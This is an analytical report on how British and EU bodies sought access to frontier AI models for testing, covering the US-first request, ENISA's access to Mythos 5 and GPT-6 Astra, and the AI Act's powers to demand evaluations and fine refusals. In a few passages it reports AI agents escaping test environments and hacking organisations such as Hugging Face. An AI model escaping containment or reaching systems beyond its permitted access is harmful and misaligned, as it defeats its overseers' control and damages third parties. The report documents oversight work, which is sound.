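The official's phrase "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra. American agencies may have finished with Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before the release, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Nobody has said when the White House first made its request, so it is not certain that it came before Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Stan, citing Politico, says only that Anthropic appears to have agreed so far.

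A request to let the United States go first doesn't rule out British testing before a model's launch, but it may leave little time for it, because UK AISI's testing periods have sometimes lasted a week or less. If American agencies used all the time before launch, asking the British to wait would have the same effect as asking the developer to exclude them.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Some coverage treated these as further models denied to Britain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says Anthropic declined for a second time to submit a model. But the article's evidence is Politico's account of a request to hold back models, which does not show that the companies held back these three. Neither company answered Kelly's questions.

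Some observers saw a lasting change. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called the Mythos 5.1 decision only the start and considered any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it could see a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The official's remark about American companies fits this view fairly well. An American lawyer, Preston Byrne, blamed British rules on online speech instead, but neither of the reasons given to Politico supports that.

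### The October reversal

The policy seems to have lasted only a few more weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the report but had no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The reversal is less certain than the request because the Telegraph is the only source for it.

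According to Reuters' summary of the Telegraph story, the White House had asked developers not to share models with UK AISI at all before release. Politico had reported a milder request, to wait for the American review. Because the accounts differ, it is unclear whether the administration has dropped US-first review altogether or still expects to go first and has only stopped objecting to British tests before launch.

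Either way, the reversal permits developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to share models with London but does not oblige them to, and the administration could renew its request for the next model. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner was still asking whether the unpublished framework prevents sharing with foreign governments.

In September The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 had been an exception. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about four weeks after the reported reversal. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That looks more open than the American-only launch of Mythos 5.1, but it concerns customers and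 does not show whether UK AISI tested the model before its release. The reported reversal also does not show whether the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, because OpenAI was free to share that model or withhold it.

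## What the EU was offered, and when

By September 2026, when UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, EU officials had been talking to Anthropic about Mythos for about five months. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. The AI Office, which is the regulator, had held talks with Anthropic and received an offer from OpenAI, but the Commission did not confirm at any of the stages described below that the office had a model to test.

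| Date | Model | European body | What it had | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | None | AI Office | No model evaluations | Not applicable | Thurnherr and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | BSI (Germany) | Talks, no testing | After restricted release | Head of the BSI |
| 6 May 2026 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | AI Office | Talks, no access | After restricted release | Director of the AI Office |
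| 11 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Undecided: ENISA, AI Office or DG CNECT | An offer | After release | OpenAI and the Commission |
| About 31 May 2026 | Mythos, probably the Preview (Anthropic) | ENISA | An offer, terms still open | After restricted release | ENISA spokesperson |
| About 12 June 2026 | Mythos (Anthropic) | ENISA | Loss of the offer | After restricted release | Bloomberg's reporting |
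| By 10 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ENISA | Access | Unclear; public release was on 3 September | Commission spokesperson |
| By 10 September 2026 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | ENISA | Access, tests under way | About three months after restricted release | Commission spokesperson |
| 10 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | ENISA | No access | After restricted release | Commission spokesperson |

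### Before Mythos

There is little evidence from before 2026. Thurnherr and colleagues found that the AI Office had not evaluated any models by March 2025. According to The Decoder, the office's regular contact with Anthropic in April 2026 took place under the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) suggests that little testing took place in the EU. In it, the Commission acknowledges that most of the leading external organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It says there is an urgent need to bring some of that expertise to the EU, and promises to support a European evaluation capacity, with a target date of 2027. This capacity would also help the AI Office.

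This seems inconsistent with a regular programme of pre-release testing at the AI Office. The passage concerns outside evaluators, though, so it does not rule out an unannounced test by the office itself.

The AI Office may also have learned about unreleased models from Model Reports, the safety documents on individual models that developers send it if they sign the Code of Practice. The European Commission notes in the plan that developers must include any available reports from external evaluators. The office could therefore have read UK AISI's findings about a model without using the model itself. Those findings would be valuable, but the office could not check them or try an attack that the British testers had not thought of.

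### The hearing of 6 May

In April, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

At a hearing of the European Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that the office had held discussions with Anthropic but that they had not led to access to Mythos, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. As the director's own account, this is the best evidence on the office in this period.

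Sioli also told the committee that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. Since the office had no access to the model, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and others had said about it. She thought the jump in hacking ability came from a wider improvement in the model and expected other developers' models to follow.

When discussing what the office could do, Sioli pointed to its enforcement powers, which would begin on 2 August. She noted that Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice and hoped the company would take every precaution before any release of Mythos to the general public. Anthropic had not committed to such a release, so she offered little plan for the model while only selected partners could use it.

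Anthropic declined the invitation to attend, reportedly because of the short notice. Other speakers played down the problem. Hans de Vries, whom LaCasse describes as a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch their own flaws. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, of the Commission's DG CNECT, told the committee that the discussion should not be all about Mythos and that Europe should get on with applying the cybersecurity laws it already had. Both arguments had merit, but they were also convenient to make when the EU had no access.

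Many politicians were more worried. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, to warn that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had also demanded access, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports.

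The letter requested access for ENISA, not the AI Office. The finance ministers and the central bank were worried about the software that European banks run on, which is also closer to ENISA's work than to the supervision of Anthropic. Much of the pressure on Anthropic was therefore to help Europe defend itself, which a developer could do without giving the AI Office anything.

### OpenAI's offer

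The first offer came from OpenAI, which proposed on 11 May to give the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The model's restricted release had begun on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), and GPT-5.5 itself had been public since April. The offer therefore came after deployment, whereas UK AISI and CAISI had both had pre-deployment access to GPT-5.5.

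The offer was part of OpenAI's EU Cyber Action Plan. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs the company's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission about it and said OpenAI had begun contacting member states. He said he aimed to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. The Parliament Magazine reported that the plan also included security briefings with OpenAI's engineers.

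This looks more like a customer programme that OpenAI extended to governments than a safety test. It also included businesses, some of which had access before the EU institutions. Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica were among the European companies that already had GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. But Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, described access in terms closer to supervision, saying it would let the Commission follow the model's deployment closely and deal with security concerns.

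Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, reports that OpenAI listed the AI Office among the European bodies that would get access. Newman and Figueiredo (2026), in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, say that OpenAI planned to offer the office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

These were only plans, since Regnier said on the same day that the recipient was still undecided. Reports that OpenAI was already sharing the model were exaggerated, as was the headline of LaCasse's article, which presents access as granted although the article itself describes an offer. Regnier's account is more reliable because he spoke for the institution that would receive the model and had good reason to announce any success.

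OpenAI seems to have kept its promise at least in part. On 10 September Regnier said that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, The New Indian Express reported. He used the plural, so ENISA had more than Astra, and GPT-5.5-Cyber may well have been among the others. He did not list them or say when they arrived. He also did not mention the AI Office, so it remains unconfirmed whether the office ever got the access OpenAI described in May.

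### Whether the Commission asked for Mythos

By 11 May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos. It is unclear whether the Commission had asked for the model, since reporters came away from the same briefing with three different accounts.

The Parliament Magazine wrote that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access and failed. Tolomia wrote that the Commission had not yet begun talks about access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Bloomberg journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, and he avoided the question. He said only that an outcome like the one with OpenAI would be ideal.

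Regnier's words fit The Decoder's account best. He spoke of "good exchanges" with Anthropic and said that the talks had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. The Commission plainly wanted Mythos, and presumably someone brought that up in the four or five meetings. But the quotations do not establish that the Commission had made a formal request or that Anthropic had turned one down. It is therefore too strong to say that Anthropic refused the EU in those first five weeks. It is safer to say that Anthropic did not offer access, which still contrasts markedly with its treatment of UK AISI.

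The Commission's public statements were getting firmer. Regnier also said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos "if needed", LaCasse reports.

The first clear request in the reporting comes at the end of the month. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) cited unnamed people who said Commission officials were going to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU. Anthropic had announced the model just over seven weeks earlier. The officials may have asked before.

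Bloomberg expected the visit to take place that same Thursday, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. In either case, Anthropic responded within days.

### What ENISA had in June

Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join its partner programme, Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU agency with access to Mythos.

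Some reports say that ENISA then had access to Mythos briefly in June and lost it when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists ENISA among the Glasswing participants that lost access after the order. Constantin (2026) writes in the summary of *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA "was cut off".

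ENISA almost certainly had only a promise of access. The Next Web reported that on 1 June an ENISA spokesperson said Anthropic had offered access but the two sides were still agreeing on the conditions. The Commission spoke that day of "potential future access". Foo (2026), in *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, wrote that ENISA would get Mythos once there was an agreement. Digital Watch reports that an ENISA official also confirmed the agency had no active access at that point.

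ENISA could in theory have received the model between then and the American order of 12 June. But heise online and Constantin were both retelling a Bloomberg report, which Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* retells more precisely. It says that ENISA had been invited to join Glasswing before the order and then learned "on Friday", probably 12 June itself, that it would not get access after all. ENISA therefore seems to have lost its invitation before it received the model, and the other reports seem to have shortened this to a loss of access.

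Security was the main unresolved issue. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the EU side first had to set up a framework for secure access. At the briefing on 11 May, Politico had already asked how the Commission would stop a model from leaking if an EU body got access. Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder. Three weeks later, the lack of agreed precautions was one of the obstacles to ENISA's access.

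It is also uncertain which model Anthropic had offered. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the early June agreement covered Mythos 5, but that model came out only on 9 June. The reports from 1 June mention only "Mythos". The offer was probably for Mythos Preview, the version that Glasswing partners were using at the time, although Anthropic may have intended ENISA to move on to Mythos 5.

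The American order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, not Mythos Preview. Dragos and Cisco, two American companies, told Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, the older version. If Anthropic offered ENISA Mythos Preview, the order may not strictly have required it to withdraw the offer. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to heise online, so its reasoning is unknown.

The Commission confirmed that ENISA was still due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, six days after the order. The two sides had arranged the meeting before Washington intervened, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. The Commission had not yet said whether ENISA would join Glasswing or on what terms.

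### What ENISA had in September

On 10 September, about 100 days after the offer, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The export controls had been in force for 18 of those days. According to Bloomberg, as retold in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Anthropic and the EU had spent months arguing about the nature and scope of the access.

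That was about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and three months after Mythos 5 had gone to its first partners. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, and the Commission's spokesperson said that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1. UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either, but it had worked with early snapshots of Mythos 5 before the June launch, when Anthropic could still make changes.

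OpenAI's model reached ENISA much faster. The Next Web says the agency had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. That is an upper limit, because Regnier said only that access to Astra came before access to Mythos 5, and gave no date for either. ENISA may have received Astra before the public did, which would make this the only known instance here of pre-deployment access for an EU body.

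Neither case shows the AI Act's powers at work. The power to test a model is in Article 92 and belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA. The Next Web wrongly says that Article 55 lets regulators examine the most capable models, and presents ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system that the law was meant to create. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests a voluntary arrangement.

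ENISA's tests probably also serve a different purpose from a regulator's. According to Techzine, ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. In its July action plan, the European Commission promised a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, run by ENISA and the Commission's research centre. Participants would arrange their own access to a model and test it on simulated networks to learn how well it finds and repairs flaws. According to the plan, the platform is not for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. Part of that job would go to a separate evaluation capacity planned for 2027, which is meant to assess systemic risks and developers' safeguards against them.

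The Commission has not said whether the tests of Mythos 5 are part of the platform. If they follow the same approach, ENISA may learn a lot about weaknesses in European software but little about whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough.

The July plan also responds to what happened in June. The Commission and ENISA are supposed to write guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers can give European organisations access to models with strong hacking abilities. It would set out who should qualify and what security they need, and encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned partner programmes. It would also cover what to do when a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. But it would create no new obligations, so a developer could ignore it.

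The AI Office's own contact with developers has since moved towards written questions. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, and by 6 December it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such replies can be very informative, but they are the companies' own descriptions of their models.

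### What remains undisclosed

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, as The Next Web points out. The name Mythos 5 implies reduced safeguards, but the name GPT-6 Astra does not. ENISA may have the same version as any paying customer or one that refuses fewer requests, and the two could produce very different results in a hacking test.

The terms are mostly secret too. The Next Web guessed in June that the two sides disagreed about data protection, which systems ENISA could test and whether it could share its findings with member states. These guesses are plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed them. It is also unknown how long the access lasts and whether Anthropic can end it at will.

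Cost might matter more than it seems. Glasswing participants were paying $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, and in June it was still unresolved whether ENISA would get commercial terms. At those prices, one attempt at a simulated network attack would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 if it used the full 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed. UK AISI made ten attempts for each model.

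For the AI Office, the most important unknown is who sees the results, which Regnier left open in September. The AI Office gains from the arrangement only if ENISA may pass on its findings. It could then learn something about Mythos 5 from an independent source without using its legal powers. The July plan says that ENISA should "aggregate outcomes" from the future testing platform, and that companies which contribute test environments may receive combined results. Anthropic's terms could be stricter.

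Access at the national level is also hard to trace. OpenAI was contacting member states directly in May, so some national agencies may have received GPT-5.5-Cyber without any announcement from Brussels. Germany's BSI may have got further than its April talks with Anthropic. France and Spain also have public bodies that work on AI safety, and Anthropic or OpenAI could have approached them separately.

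Regnier's statements in May and September concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Google, xAI, Meta or Mistral offered the AI Office or ENISA anything comparable. Mistral is especially interesting because by June the French company was working with the bank BNP Paribas on a European alternative to Mythos, and the EU would not need the US government's goodwill to test it.

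## How the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model

ENISA apparently got Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to share them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model without the developer's agreement. Under Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, test models and order changes through the AI Office, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses.

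### Why the powers came a year after the duties

Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of a "model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, must also assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year.

The gap comes from the Act's timetable, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but several chapters started earlier. The chapter containing the developers' duties started in August 2025, as did the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101. The Commission's investigative powers are in a chapter with no early start, so they began on 2 August 2026.

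Article 113 gives no reason for the gap. The Commission's explanation, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes it as a year in which developers had to comply before enforcement began. The AI Office spent that year holding "technical compliance dialogues", talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. It says these talks remain its first tool of choice after enforcement begins in August, and it keeps the formal powers for when they are not enough.

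In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. The powers over general-purpose models started on time, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

### Alerts and requests for information

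The Act provides for warnings from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert on the second ground could expose a developer that had avoided the stricter duties for that class. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

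After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers once it has informed the AI Board, a committee of representatives from the member states. It does not have to act, and it can use most of its powers without an alert. The panel had only recently met for the first time when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* on 31 July.

Warnings may well come from other sources. The same announcement introduced a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Such channels could be valuable. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test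 environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

The Commission's simplest power is to request information under Article 91. It can demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn the developer about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

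The AI Office may invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" before it sends such a request, demands access to a model or orders changes. When considering a demand for access, the office can use the dialogue to ask about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. The dialogue is optional at every stage, so a developer cannot insist on one to gain time.

### When the AI Office may test a model

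*Article 92* of the AI Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The office may evaluate any general-purpose model to find out whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

To check compliance, the AI Office must first request information and find the answers insufficient, but it can investigate a systemic risk without that step, which matters when it needs to act quickly. The words "in particular" also mean that an alert is a typical reason for an investigation, not a condition. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an explainer published by Lawfare, mentions only insufficient information or an alert as triggers, which makes the power look narrower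 than it is. If another model like Mythos Preview worried the AI Office, the office could evaluate it without requesting information first, provided the Act covered the model at that stage.

The AI Office would still have to consult the AI Board. Article 92 does not give the Board a veto or set a period for the consultation, so this should not prevent an evaluation if the office is determined to carry it out. But through the consultation, representatives of the member states will know about a planned evaluation before it begins.

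Article 55 puts duties on the developers of models with systemic risk, including a duty to test their own models. A developer could fulfil all of these duties without letting an official use the model, so The Next Web was mistaken in placing the Commission's power to demand access in that article.

When the Commission demands access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Neither the Act nor the more detailed rules fix the length of the deadline, so the Commission decides it case by case. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The AI Office could therefore be testing a model within days of a demand, or it could spend weeks discussing the timetable with the developer.

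### What access can include

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention model weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) addresses weights and sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work.

The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026 and published it the next day. Under its final article, it took effect on the twentieth day after publication, 10 August. That was eight days after the Commission gained the power to demand access. The delay probably made no practical difference, because nothing suggests that the Commission tried to test a model during those eight days.

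The regulation's list of what the Commission may request is long:

- access through an API, and "internal access";
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while a tester is interacting with it.

Access may include everything the developer's own employees can use. On paper, this is much more access than Anthropic gave UK AISI for its sabotage tests of Mythos 5.

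Some less prominent provisions may be just as useful to testers. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection. A simulated network attack like UK AISI's can take so many tokens that a developer could make the test impractical by providing a very slow API, without formally refusing anything. The developer must also avoid technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. That ought to cover filters that block hacking requests in a test of hacking ability, although the regulation does not mention safeguards by name.

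The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot record what the testers do. The regulation allows this only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, and the AI Office would then have to write new ones.

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for weights if API access were enough. A developer might also argue that the implementing regulation goes too far, since it cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does. The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover weights, but a company might still challenge that in court.

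The AI Office may run the tests itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. Article 68, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the experts to have relevant technical skill and be independent of AI developers. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider any owners, managers, staff or resources an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout the appointment.

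A developer can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for the Commission to dismiss the expert only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. In voluntary testing, by contrast, the developer chooses whom to let in.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

If the Commission is dissatisfied with what it finds, it can request measures from the developer under Article 93. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine, so these requests are in effect orders. The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation, or to take steps to reduce a systemic risk. It can also have the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

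The Commission can issue the second kind of order, which requires a developer to reduce a systemic risk, only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 attaches no such condition to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission have a model withdrawn without testing it, but would require a test before the Commission could order a better filter. The EU's courts would presumably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, and testing would be the obvious way to get it. Without access to a model, the AI Office will find it hard to order anything specific about the model's safety.

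The Act also has a gentler option, in which the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk voluntarily. The Commission can then make that commitment binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct and so avoid a formal finding against them.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This looks like a power to stop a launch, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before a model is released.

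### The fine for refusing access

Published accounts disagree about what a refusal could cost. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that ignore a request for information or deny access for an evaluation. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* contains no such lower tier. It lists four breaches:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
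- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for each of the four is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lower figures probably come from the Act's general penalties. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide from a compliance vendor, lists 1% or €7.5 million among those penalties for incorrect information and treats the fines under Article 101 separately.

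The difference is large for a big company. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for refusing access would be €600 million, whereas Christoph's figure would give €200 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is the fixed €15 million because 3% of turnover would be less than that. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore still be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so an American company does not lower its maximum fine by selling little in Europe.

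These are maximums, and the Commission would have to justify the actual amount. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

Fining a developer also takes time. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file, though in many cases only its outside lawyers and experts will see the unredacted documents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes. So even if a developer flatly refused to give access to a model, the Commission would probably not fine it until long after the model's launch.

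The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the breach if the conduct continues. The five years start again each time the Commission sends a request for information, demands access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court.

It is less clear whether the Commission can keep penalising a company that still refuses. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally means a charge for each day of delay, when it describes how to set the amount. But the sentence that grants the power mentions only fines. If a developer could pay one fine and still withhold its model, the richest companies might accept that cost. Articles 90 to 93 do not let officials enter a company's offices and copy the weights. The Commission's stronger threat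 is probably to restrict the model in the EU.

### The people who would do the testing

Employee-level access is of little use without staff who know how to use it. The reported size of the AI Office's team varies, mostly because the figures cover different groups. In late July, The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put it at 38. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had "over 40" people, who are very likely the same few dozen.

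Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a wider count of 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027.

The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. The Commission would then need to add about 50 people over the following three years to meet that recommendation, though the comparison is rough because Pour Demain may not count the same jobs.

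The AI Office's hiring record is mixed. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the whole office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. In June 2026 the Commission gave the total as more than 140. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until July 2026, when it named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems. However, Transformer noted that the safety unit had attracted good people, including one from Google and one from UK AISI.

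Besides testing frontier models, the office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

Contractors will do part of the work. In May 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth €9 million, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) records. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, refers expressly to the office's tasks under Articles 89, 92 and 93, so the Commission was preparing for evaluations more than a year before it could demand any. Five of the six contracts cover one type of risk each:

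- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control over AI;
- harmful manipulation;
- wider risks to society.

The sixth contract is for software and computing infrastructure to test AI agents. The contractors for the risk areas are supposed to develop tests that only the Commission can see, which would make it harder for developers to train models to pass them. They also have to be available for more demanding work, such as attacking a model's safeguards or running "uplift studies", experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Nine million euros is not much for all this, since it averages €1.5 million per contract and the contract for weapons risks runs for three years.

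The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the consortium that won that contract, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI's main partners are SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling, and SecureBio, which also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April. Such work complicates the Commission's choice of experts, because the best evaluators have usually gained their skills by working with developers, and the implementing regulation requires the Commission to treat recent contracts with developers as a possible threat to independence. The regulation does not ban such experts outright, but if the Commission applied it strictly, it could rule out some of the most capable testers.

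The contractors also may not be able to run an Article 92 evaluation under their existing contracts. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to choose experts from the scientific panel, through a call for applications or under the EU's procurement rules. The 2025 tender might count as procurement under those rules, but the Commission would still have to appoint the contractors for the evaluation and check their independence.

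For now, the contractors' biggest difficulty may be getting models to test. The Next Web reported that in the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. Article 92 should solve this problem.

### What the Commission has used so far

As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model. Its clearest known use of the new powers came in October, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their escaped AI agents. The agents had hacked other organisations, and the Commission wanted to know whether any of them were in the EU, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, Stanciuc reports.

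There may have been an earlier and much larger round of requests. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 developers on 29 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with one set of questions about safety and another about copyright. This would be important if true, because Christoph had argued that questioning every signatory of the Code of Practice would establish routine supervision, whereas waiting for something to go wrong would make the office look reactive. But Forkast's report is weak evidence, because it does not come from the Commission and 29 August was a Saturday, an unusual day to send official letters.

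News reports have used the word "investigation" loosely. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but by December the Commission would confirm only that it had asked questions. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January. They probably mean proceedings that could end in a fine, which are separate from an evaluation. The Commission can demand access to a model before opening such proceedings, or open them without demanding access.

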